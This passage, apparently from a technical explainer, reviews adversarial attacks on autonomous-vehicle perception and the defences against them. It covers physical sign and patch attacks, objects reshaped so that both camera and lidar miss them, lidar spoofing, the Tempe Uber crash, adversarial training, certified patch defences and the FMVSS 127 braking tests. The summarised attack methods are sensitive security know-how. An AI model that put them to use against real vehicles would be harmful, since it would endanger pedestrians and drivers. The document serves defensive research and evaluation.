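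The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the attacks weren't made for. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had reported that its signs consistently fooled a commercial system, but success against one system is weak evidence that an attack will work on others.

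Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the failures. They showed each of four stationary cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the cars still displayed the sign at the right place. Once such a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's position until it has driven past. An attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment of the approach to hide a sign, but only once to make the car register a false one.

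If the approach consists of m periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, then

- a hiding attack succeeds with probability xᵐ
- a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If each attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five periods (x = 0.5, m = 5), hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and creating a false one succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to measured success rates, and the estimate for one hiding attack fell from 57% to 7%, even with full knowledge of the detector. For attacks from another paper that didn't use such knowledge, the estimates were 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for creating a false one.

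Stored signs can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the only car they fooled did store signs. The differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably matter too.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at that speed, but only 4.5 seconds at 40 km/h, so the system had about five times as long to detect each sign. The researchers counted a trial as a success when the sign failed to appear on the dashboard, and they did not measure braking in any trial.

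Pedestrians would benefit less from this kind of storage because they move. A sign's position remains useful for a minute, but a person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.5 seconds. Software that kept a pedestrian's old position for long would make the car brake for an empty spot, so a single good detection protects a pedestrian only briefly.

### What other sensors add

A printed pattern on clothing changes what a camera records but not the wearer's body. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, and thermal cameras measure heat, so each can detect a person without relying on the colours that misled the camera. These sensors also differ from people in what they respond to and what they ignore.

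| Sensor | What it records | How it helps | How it can disagree with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Works in darkness and fog, and picks out movement | A small metal object can return a stronger signal than a person |
| Lidar | Distances to many points, from reflected laser pulses | Works in darkness, and shows that a projected figure has no body | A mannequin and a person have almost the same shape |
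| Thermal camera | Heat given off by surfaces | Shows a warm body against a cold road at night | A person in a thick coat, or on a hot day, may barely stand out |

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent. If the car brakes when either one detects a person, it misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, which is more than either sensor alone, but it also brakes for fewer false alarms. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm in 1% of scenes, the car brakes falsely in 0.01% of scenes under the second rule and about 2% under the first.

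Suppose a patterned shirt raises the camera's miss rate to 90%. The car then misses 9% of wearers under the first rule and 91% under the second. The second rule works better against a projected pedestrian, because the car brakes for the projection only under the first. No simple rule protects against both attacks, which may be why a car with radar still braked for a projection. The braking tests with reflective clothing showed that an extra sensor doesn't rule out ordinary failures either.

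### Objects that camera and lidar both miss

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tried to make them fail together. Stickers barely affect lidar, and laser pulses are an awkward way to mislead a camera, so the researchers changed an object's shape, which affects both sensors.

The researchers began with digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in. A program then moved points on each model's surface by up to 2 cm in each direction until neither the camera network nor the lidar network detected the object. The result looked slightly dented. The 105 people surveyed found the altered cone about as innocent as a normal one, so the human label almost certainly stayed the same, which makes this a sensitivity-based attack on two sensors at once.

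For each object, they used 100 recorded driving scenes in which the networks reliably detected the normal version. They inserted the altered version 7 m ahead of the car, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph, close to the 6.3 m calculated above. Both networks missed the cone and the bench in every scene and the toy car in at least 91%. Random dents of similar size made both networks miss the object only 8% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it in those cases.

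The physical evidence is thinner:

- A real lidar on a car recorded a printed cube 75 cm wide. The lidar network detected it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain cube. This test did not include a camera.
- A cone printed at about one-seventh scale stood on a paper road. Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while they detected a normal cone at 19.

In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attackers knew both networks completely. Cao and colleagues also tested objects on combinations of networks other than the one each object was made for. The success rate was still about 75%, though some of these combinations shared a network with the original.

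None of the objects was a person. An attacker can't move the surface of someone's body by 2 cm at chosen points, though a stiff costume or a large bag might have a similar effect. The study is therefore good evidence that two sensors can share a weakness, but it only weakly supports the idea that pedestrians could exploit it.

An attacker may not need to defeat both the camera and the lidar. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks through to the car's behaviour, describes how removing an object from the lidar data can lead to a collision if the software gives lidar priority over the camera. The attack also has to continue without long gaps and take effect close to the car. Attacks can also make the lidar detect an object that isn't there. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), laser pulses that imitate a vehicle 5 to 8 m ahead can make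 a fast-moving car brake hard.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, including lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in November 2019. No attacker was involved, and the report traces the error through almost every step of the system.

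Radar first detected the woman when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h, 5.6 seconds before the impact. That is more than three times the 1.7 seconds in the timing example, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and other | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
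| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

A person watching would have seen little change in those seconds, just a woman walking steadily across the road with a bicycle. The instability resembles a sensitivity error spread over time.

The wrong classes did harm because of how the software used them to predict the pedestrian's path. They need not have been fatal alone, since a car should also avoid hitting a bicycle or an unknown object. But each time the class changed, the prediction step discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could no longer calculate which way she was moving. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow a lane, neither of which fits someone walking across the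 lanes.

She was also crossing away from any marked crossing, and the system assigned the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians near one. Even if it had correctly and consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her movement correctly straight away. It could have used her measured movement if it had kept the label long enough.

The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms. The car covered about 19 m in that second. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake, and by then avoiding the collision required harder braking than the limit allowed. In such cases, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, which it did 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking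 whenever Uber's system was driving.

The last safeguard was the operator, who had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

The unstable classification was a perception error. The discarded positions, the lack of provision for people outside crossings, the one-second delay and the braking limit were design decisions, and the operator's distraction was a failure of supervision. A more accurate classifier might have prevented this crash, but so might a prediction step that assumed an unknown moving object would keep moving.

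### Driving models without a separate detector

The NTSB could reconstruct the crash because Uber's software recorded a class and a predicted path for the pedestrian at each moment. An *end-to-end* driving model turns sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, or into a planned path. Its stages pass activations to each other instead of lists of bounding boxes. Some of these models also output detected objects, but the driving commands don't necessarily depend on them. After a collision, engineers may be unable to tell whether the model failed to represent the pedestrian or represented them and drove on.

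Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. They disturbed the camera images but not the other sensors. In one attack they blurred the images, as sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser can do. The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, and they blurred every frame, one in 4, or one in 11.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

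| Blurred frames | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser completed the whole route with every fourth frame blurred, so penalties alone reduced its score to 18. If that was a single run, the only combination of offences that gives 18 is one collision with a pedestrian and two with vehicles (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18). The offences happened even though the lidar data and three in four camera frames were clean. A system with a separate tracker would not normally delete a track because of one bad frame in four.

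Interfuser did better with occasional blur, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller, a separate component that limits the commands. The controller's caution also made Interfuser drive so slowly that it ran out of time even without an attack, which explains its starting score of 74.

These figures come from a single 1,130 m route, and other results suggest that chance had a large effect. Interference that put coloured stripes on every fourth frame left Transfuser's score at 100 at two of its three strengths, while the same stripes on only every 11th frame lowered it to 22. Interfuser scored 100 under some attacks, which was better than its score with no attack. The collapse under constant blur is too large to dismiss as chance, but the differences between the milder attacks may mean little. People would also drive badly if everything they saw was blurred, but they would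 probably find occasional blurred frames merely annoying, so the damage from occasional blur is better evidence of a difference between people and these models.

End-to-end models can also fail when nothing disturbs their sensors. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two such models, UniAD and VAD, in scenes based on more than 500 real driving segments, and found that both did much worse when surrounding vehicles cut in or braked suddenly. These failures concern how the models respond to traffic and don't necessarily involve a mistake about what is in view.

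Engineers can still test an end-to-end model by changing its input. They can run it on a scene with a pedestrian in the car's path, remove the pedestrian from all the sensor data, and run it again. If the planned speed is the same both times, the pedestrian had no effect on it but should have. This test finds the error without a list of bounding boxes, but it can't show where in the model the error occurred.

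## Robust training and patch defences, and what they cost

Researchers can protect a network by training it on attacked images, as they did with the robust networks in the earlier comparisons. Other defences search the image for a suspicious patch or compare the outputs of several detectors. These defences usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images, add computing time, or both. Training against attacks can also make a network ignore changes that it should notice.

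### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss over the training images. *Adversarial training* instead reduces the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a norm bound ε:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label, δ is a change to the image, and L is the loss. For small photographs, researchers usually let each pixel value change by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white.

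Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a short attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their networks this way:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises it.
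3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from where it started.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has made ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, while keeping the network accurate on the unaltered ones.

Suppose a pixel starts 3 levels above its original value and the loss keeps rising with brightness. Three moves take it to 5, 7 and 9 levels above the original, and step 3 reduces the 9 to 8. If the direction then reverses, the next move takes it to 6.

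With the ten moves, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Step 5 also assumes that people would still give the attacked image its original label, which isn't always true.

### Robust accuracy and the human limit

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, with a norm bound of 8/255.

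| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best network from 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Best network overall, from 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best network with the help of 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the most robust network in RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 42.7% and classifies 75.2% of unaltered images correctly.

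Larger networks and more data would improve robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs, and the curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

To find out why the curves level off below 100%, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so the attacks had changed what people saw in many of the images. The researchers classed 727 images as invalid because too few of the four participants could recognise the original object.

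In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the participants gave the same answer, which was wrong by the original label. For example, an attack might change a picture of a horse so that both call it a deer. The network is then right to change its answer along with the human label, but the ranking counts this as an error. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

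The study estimates human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at about 90%, which matches the limit of the curves, but this assumes that people would get all 7,371 of the other images right. The attack also searched only for images that change the network's answer, not for images that change the human label while the network's answer stays the same, so robust accuracy can't measure invariance-based errors.

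### Why no single bound works

In a hypothetical row of pictures, each differs slightly from the next, and the one at position 0 is a photograph of a pedestrian. The pedestrian gradually disappears to the right, and people stop seeing a person beyond position 4. Only the light changes to the left, and people still see a person as far as −9. The table shows which answers adversarial training fixes when it starts from the photograph at 0.

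| Position | −8 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | person | person | person | person | person | person | no person |
| Answer fixed with ε = 2 | | | person | person | person | | |
| Answer fixed with ε = 6 | | person | person | person | person | person | person |

With a bound of 2, the network may still make a sensitivity-based error by changing its answer at 3 or −5, where people see a person. With a bound of 6, training causes an invariance-based error by teaching the network to answer "person" at 5, where no person is left. The larger bound still doesn't protect the picture at −8. A bound of 4 would avoid the error on the right but leave −5 and −8 unprotected.

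Tramèr and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between distance and human labels. A distance measure is *aligned* with people if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. In the example, −8 has the same label as 0 but is farther from it than 5, which has a different label, so the measure is misaligned.

Building a perfectly aligned measure of the distance between images is provably as hard as building a perfect classifier. If we had such a measure, we could store one labelled picture per class, such as a crossing with a person and an empty one, and correctly label any new picture by finding the closest stored picture. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned measure if we set the distance between two images to 0 when the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 when it doesn't.

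The proof concerns only perfect measures, so an imperfect one could still be better than counting pixel changes. But engineers can't avoid the problem of recognising people by first solving an easier problem about distance.

### A certificate for the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on handwritten digits. One of their targets was a network developed by Huan Zhang and colleagues, who proved that for 87% of test images it gives the correct original label even if an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

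To make invariance-based examples automatically, a program took a digit, then rotated, shifted and resized training images of different digits to find a similar one. It then changed the value of each pixel in the original by at most 0.4 to bring it closer to that image. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people labelled samples of the results.

The certified network gave the original label for 96 of the 100 automated examples, but agreed with people on only 63 of them (rounded to 60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. These figures mostly reflect how often the changes altered the human label, which was 37% of the time for the automated examples and 88% for the hand-made ones, because the network kept its original label almost every time, as expected from the proof.

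An undefended network did better than adversarially trained ones on invariance-based examples, which are images altered so that people give them a different label. Among automatically generated examples with changes of up to 0.3, 21 changed the human label. The undefended network gave the new label for a third of these, while a network adversarially trained with the same bound gave it for none. Against sensitivity-based attacks of that size, the trained network had a robust accuracy of 92%, compared with 0% for the undefended one. Even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network on invariance-based examples.

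This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, because the two tests have different constraints. A metamer must match the network's internal activations but can differ from the original by any amount, whereas these digits have to keep only the network's final answer and must stay within a bound.

### From digits to roads

A change of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels out of 255, far more than the 8 levels usual for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because only digit networks could withstand such large changes. They expected the trade-off to appear in other tasks as networks became more robust. The 727 invalid images suggest that the trade-off already matters for photographs at 8 levels, although CIFAR-10 pictures are unusually easy to make ambiguous because they are only 32 pixels wide.

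Road scenes contain small, faint objects too. If a distant pedestrian in black differs from the dark road behind her by at most 8 levels at every pixel, an attack within the usual bound can erase her, and adversarial training would teach the detector to report a person on an empty road. The attack can also start with the empty road and add her, and training would then teach the detector to report no person when a pedestrian is visible.

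If both original scenes were in the training set, no detector could meet both demands. If only one were, nothing in the training data would reveal the mistake. None of these studies tested a pedestrian detector, so we don't know how often this happens. Before choosing a bound, engineers could find out by measuring how faint the pedestrians in their training images are.

Certification also reduces accuracy more on photographs than on digits. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the same method as the certified digit network classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly, and its proof covers 32.2% of test images.

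### Testing a claim of robustness

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". Without adversarial training, it appeared to match or beat the best robust networks. The network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, and small classifiers attached to its layers each score every class. A final step, CrossMax, rescales the scores so that no single layer can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. An attacker who fools one or two layers therefore shouldn't be able to decide the answer.

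Attacks on this network also produced changes that people could recognise. When an attack altered a blank image to raise the network's score for "cat", cat-like features appeared. Robust networks often behave this way, so the result looked like evidence that the defence worked.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defended networks with the published code and designed attacks specifically for them. The table shows how accuracy fell as they strengthened the attack, always within the bound of 8/255.

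| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A standard attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, but optimised with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaging over the network's random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence had made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find but had not removed them. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and the noise and CrossMax made the loss so jagged that the gradient rarely led to an adversarial example. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Replacing CrossMax with an average smoothed the loss, and the images the attack then found also fooled the complete defence.

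A simple check could have exposed the weakness of the original test. The researchers retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one only 60% of the time.

Evaluations of attacks can be wrong too. An early version of the report used changes up to ten times larger than the bound allowed, because of a programming error that Fort discovered. The corrected tests used only 100 images from each collection, but the drop from 62% to 11% is far too large to be due to chance. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported higher scores for larger networks that they had adversarially trained, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't test those networks because they were not public.

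Similar cases are common enough that RobustBench lists the best known attack result beside the AutoAttack score. Under the best known attack, one defence's score fell from 71.3% to 64.2%, and another's from 18.5% to 7.4%. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that an ensemble defence based on image transformations was less robust than expected against *adaptive attacks*, which attackers design to defeat a particular defence. A high score against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new defence is robust.

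### Finding and removing a patch

The 8/255 bound allows only faint noise across a whole image. A printed shirt changes far fewer pixels but can change them completely, so the robust accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a model resists patches.

Some defences look for the patch and remove it. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) dampens areas where brightness changes sharply, Jedi looks for areas with unusually complex texture, and Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a second network to outline a patch and cover it. JPEG compression is cruder and discards fine detail across the whole image. None of these methods is guaranteed to stop a patch attack.

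In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own defence of the same name. They digitally pasted a rectangular or square patch onto people in 426 photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the person, gave the wrong class or drew a badly placed box. The last two columns give the mean average precision on unaltered images and the processing time relative to the undefended detector.

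| Defence | Success, rectangular patch | Success, square patch | Precision, unaltered images | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 59% | 0.562 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 67% | 57% | 0.537 | 6.7 |
| LGS | 56% | 30% | 0.472 | 1.1 |
| SAC | 64% | 12% | 0.558 | 5.6 |
| Jedi | 59% | 33% | not given | not given |
| ObjectSeeker | 52% | 34% | 0.557 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training on stop-sign patches | 68% | 65% | 0.539 | 1 |
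| AdROD, continuous mode | 17% | 9% | 0.541 | 13.1 |

SAC stopped most square patches, the kind its developers mainly designed it for, but few rectangular ones. Adversarially training a detector on stop-sign patches cut the success rate of the same kind of attack on stop signs from 70–85% to 15–19%, but gave no useful protection against attacks on the detection of people.

The attackers in this comparison optimised their patches against the undefended detector, so the table shows how well the defences work against attackers who don't know about them. An attacker who knows that a defence looks for sharp or complex texture can use a smooth patch. LGS and Jedi both made one such patch slightly more effective. It hid a stop sign in 38% of images with no defence, 41% with LGS and 48% with Jedi.

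### Certified detection by covering parts of the image

ObjectSeeker, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2023, covers different parts of the image in turn, runs the detector on each version and combines the results. It doesn't need to recognise the patch, because if one of the covers hides the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on that version.

A simplified example shows how this can give a guarantee. Suppose an image is 640 pixels wide and the patch is at most 64 pixels wide. We make nine copies of the image and cover a different vertical strip in each. The strips are 128 pixels wide and start 64 pixels apart, so together they span the image, and at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. With the patch covered, that copy is identical to the same copy of the unaltered scene. So if the detector finds the pedestrian in all nine copies of the unaltered scene,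 it must also find her in at least one copy of the attacked scene, whatever is printed on the patch.

The guarantee applies only to one patch of limited size, and only if the detector can find the pedestrian with any strip in place. A distant pedestrian only 20 pixels wide disappears behind a 128-pixel strip. If a pedestrian wears the patch on her chest, every strip that covers the whole patch probably hides most of her too, so the guarantee is probably lost for patterns worn there. This fits the results in the table, where ObjectSeeker did poorly against patches that overlapped their target. Those failures don't disprove its guarantee, which never covered every object.

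Knowing how a certified defence works can help an attacker only if the attack breaks the conditions of the guarantee. In 2024, Chaoxiang He and colleagues described DorPatch, an attack that spreads its pattern over several places in an image to evade certified defences that rely on covering part of it.

Slow processing is the larger problem for a car. The undefended detector processed 66.9 frames a second on a small computer for vehicles and robots. ObjectSeeker would take 96.6 times as long, or about 1.4 seconds per frame, and a car at 40 km/h travels 16 m in that time. Running the covered versions of each frame in parallel would reduce the delay but require much more hardware.

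### AdROD: a detector that keeps changing

A patch works best on the detector it was made for. AdROD therefore generates new versions of the detector while the car is driving, so an attacker can't know exactly which ones will process the next frame.

A second network, called a HyperNetwork, turns random numbers into changes to the detector's weights. Generating every weight directly would have required about 635 million parameters. Wu and colleagues reduced this to about 10 million by computing each layer's change as the product of two thin matrices:

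Θ′ = Θ + BA

For a layer with 256 by 256 weights, B is 256 by 4 and A is 4 by 256, so the HyperNetwork has to produce 2,048 values instead of 65,536. The same random numbers also determine how the program shuffles the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image. Each version of the detector learns to process images shuffled in its own way, and the shuffling breaks up the fine structure of a patch.

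Neither varying the weights nor shuffling the pixels was enough alone. An attack on stop signs succeeded in 73% of images against the undefended detector. Varied weights reduced this to 61%, shuffled pixels to 50%, and both together to 20%. The ensembles kept every box that any of their ten detectors produced, which added false detections and lowered precision on unaltered images from 0.562 to 0.424.

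AdROD's continuous mode recovers most of that loss by measuring how much the ten detectors' scores differ. A patch rarely affects all ten equally, so their scores for a hidden object vary widely, while their scores for ordinary false alarms tend to be similar. AdROD keeps the high-confidence boxes and a few low-confidence ones whose scores vary most, then merges them with the original detector's results. Precision rises to 0.541, but the system processes only 5.4 frames a second. At that speed, the 1.7 seconds in the earlier timing example would cover only 9 frames, and a tracker that needs four detections in a row would use nearly half of them.

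An on-demand mode saves time by running the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes for three frames. It normally runs at 68.7 frames a second and averages 13.9 under attack. But it can't help if the detector never found the object, as might happen when a pedestrian in a patterned coat steps out from behind a van.

The physical tests used stop signs. As a camera approached a patched sign from 20 m, the attack succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames with the defence in continuous mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode. The defence was less effective in an outside security challenge, where a car drove at 20 km/h with a different camera. Without a defence, two versions of the patch succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames. The defence reduced these rates to 22% and 31% in continuous mode, and to 34% and 35% in on-demand mode. In a driving simulator, at speeds of up to 40 km/h, the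 car missed no stops in continuous mode but missed a few at the highest speed in on-demand mode.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how AdROD worked but not which random numbers it would use. The best of these attacks on stop signs succeeded in 26% of images, compared with 20% for an attacker who knew only the original detector. This result is less reassuring because the attackers made worse patches when they practised on ten generated detectors than when they practised on two. The patches from ten detectors hid the sign even from the undefended detector in only 22–33% of images, compared with 62–63% for the patches from two.

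Wu and colleagues conclude that it is hard for one patch to fool many detectors. They may be right, but their search may also have missed patches that can, just as the first attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" missed weaknesses in that defence. Zhang and colleagues needed up to 100 random samples per step to break it. AdROD's results all come from its developers, and it has no mathematical guarantee, so it needs the same kind of independent attack before anyone relies on it.

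### Projected figures need a different check

AdROD doesn't address fake objects, because it looks for real ones that a patch has hidden. Adding more detectors won't help much if they all classify a flat picture as a person. Covering parts of the image doesn't reveal a projection either.

A check for projections has to use information that the detector ignored, such as the cues in the defence that Nassi and colleagues proposed. Image checks of this kind give no guarantee, because an attacker who knows about them could replace the projection with a cardboard cut-out, which is opaque and receives the same light as its surroundings.

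The main drawback is that a check may reject real people. Suppose it catches 99% of projections and wrongly rejects one real pedestrian in 1,000. If cars encounter a million real pedestrians for every projected one, the check would reject about 1,000 real people for each projection it caught. It would be safer for a car to respond to a suspicious result by slowing down and consulting another sensor than by ignoring the figure.

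### Training the right invariances directly

The certified digit network did well on ordinary test images even though it ignored differences that people see. Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial example to explain how this can happen. Each input has two values. The first is either +0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true label. The second is either +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the training data.

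Adversarial training with a bound of 0.6 teaches the network to rely on the second value, because a change of that size can't reverse its sign. But the same change can move the first value from +0.5 to −0.1, which changes the true label while the network's answer stays the same. In road images, the white stripes of a crossing might act like the second value. They are large and bright and often appear with pedestrians, so a detector trained to resist noise might rely on them more than on a faint figure.

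*Data augmentation* can break such links by adding altered copies of training images that keep the original labels. In the artificial example, giving the second value a random sign would force the network to use the first. In the crossing example, engineers could add pictures of pedestrians with the crossing's stripes removed and pictures of empty crossings.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this with digits, combining small rotations and shifts with adversarial training. These networks agreed with people more often on invariance-based examples than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network. Augmentation also teaches only the invariances that engineers think of. Training on altered textures, for example, did not make metamers easier for people to recognise. The alternative loss that Jacobsen and colleagues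 proposed doesn't need a list of changes, but the network must be invertible.

People could judge which changes matter without such a list by labelling attacked images during training. Engineers could then correct or discard the images whose label had changed. Bartoldson and colleagues report early signs that attacks used in training also create invalid images. Labelling them would be difficult because their best network trained on 500 million samples. The attack on each sample also depends on the network's current weights, so people would have to label the images during training.

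A second model, trained on a smaller set of human labels, could stand in for people. But it would have to recognise the differences that the first network misses, and distance measures have the same problem. An imperfect model might still catch the most obvious cases, such as an attack that erases a pedestrian.

Captions are an easier source of human judgement to obtain, because people have already written them for huge numbers of images. In the 2026 comparison of 31 networks, the models trained on images with text made the most consistently human-like errors, and another 2026 test found that guidance from language made networks rely more on shape. Neither result shows that captions protect a detector from attack, and a caption may omit a small figure at the side of the road. Reznik and colleagues also found no significant link between robustness and agreement with people among 17 robust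 classifiers.

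## What vehicle tests and safety rules check

A track test can show that a condition does not affect a car's braking only if the testers vary that condition. If the dummy wears a black top and blue trousers in every run, a car can pass even if it would not brake for someone wearing reflective strips.

### The American braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets performance requirements for automatic braking in nearly all new cars and light trucks in the United States. The government's online copy of the rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, describes these pedestrian tests:

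| Pedestrian dummy | Car's speed, km/h | Dummy's speed, km/h | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, crossing from the right into the edge of the car's path | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight |
| Adult, crossing from the right to the middle | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
| Adult, crossing from the left | 10–60 | 8 | Daylight |
| Child, crossing from behind two parked cars | 10–50 | 5 | Daylight |
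| Adult, standing with their back to the car | 10–55 | 0 | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |
| Adult, walking away from the car | 10–65 | 5 | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams |

The car must warn the driver and avoid all contact. Testers can pick any speed in the range, so a carmaker can't prepare for just a few speeds. But "daylight" means at least 2,000 lux and "dark" means at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk, most street lighting, and the 10 and 20 lux levels used in IIHS tests. The tests never include a child in the dark, so a car that failed to brake for any child at night could still pass. They also take place on a dry surface, without rain or fog.

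The dummy's appearance hardly varies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) specifies black hair, a face without eyes or a mouth, a black torso and arms, blue legs and black feet. The legs move as the dummy walks, and its surface reflects radar and near-infrared light within set limits. The specification doesn't include a body temperature, so a car that relied on a thermal camera to recognise people might miss the dummy.

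People can see that the test dummy isn't a person, but the car has to ignore that difference to pass. A detector that responded only to real people would fail, so engineers who add a check for fake pedestrians have to make sure it still counts the dummy as a pedestrian.

FMVSS 127 also limits false braking. In one test the car drives over a steel plate at 80 km/h, and in another it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. In both, the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g of braking. Neither test includes a picture or projection of a person, so a car that stops for projected pedestrians can pass. The rule also requires the system to detect malfunctions and blocked sensors and alert the driver, but a patterned shirt doesn't cause a malfunction or block a sensor.

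NHTSA adopted its automatic emergency braking rule in May 2024. Six months later, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test and clarified the warning signals. Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move this deadline to 1 September 2031. The proposal is open to public comment, and despite the title, 2029 remains the legal deadline until NHTSA issues a final rule.

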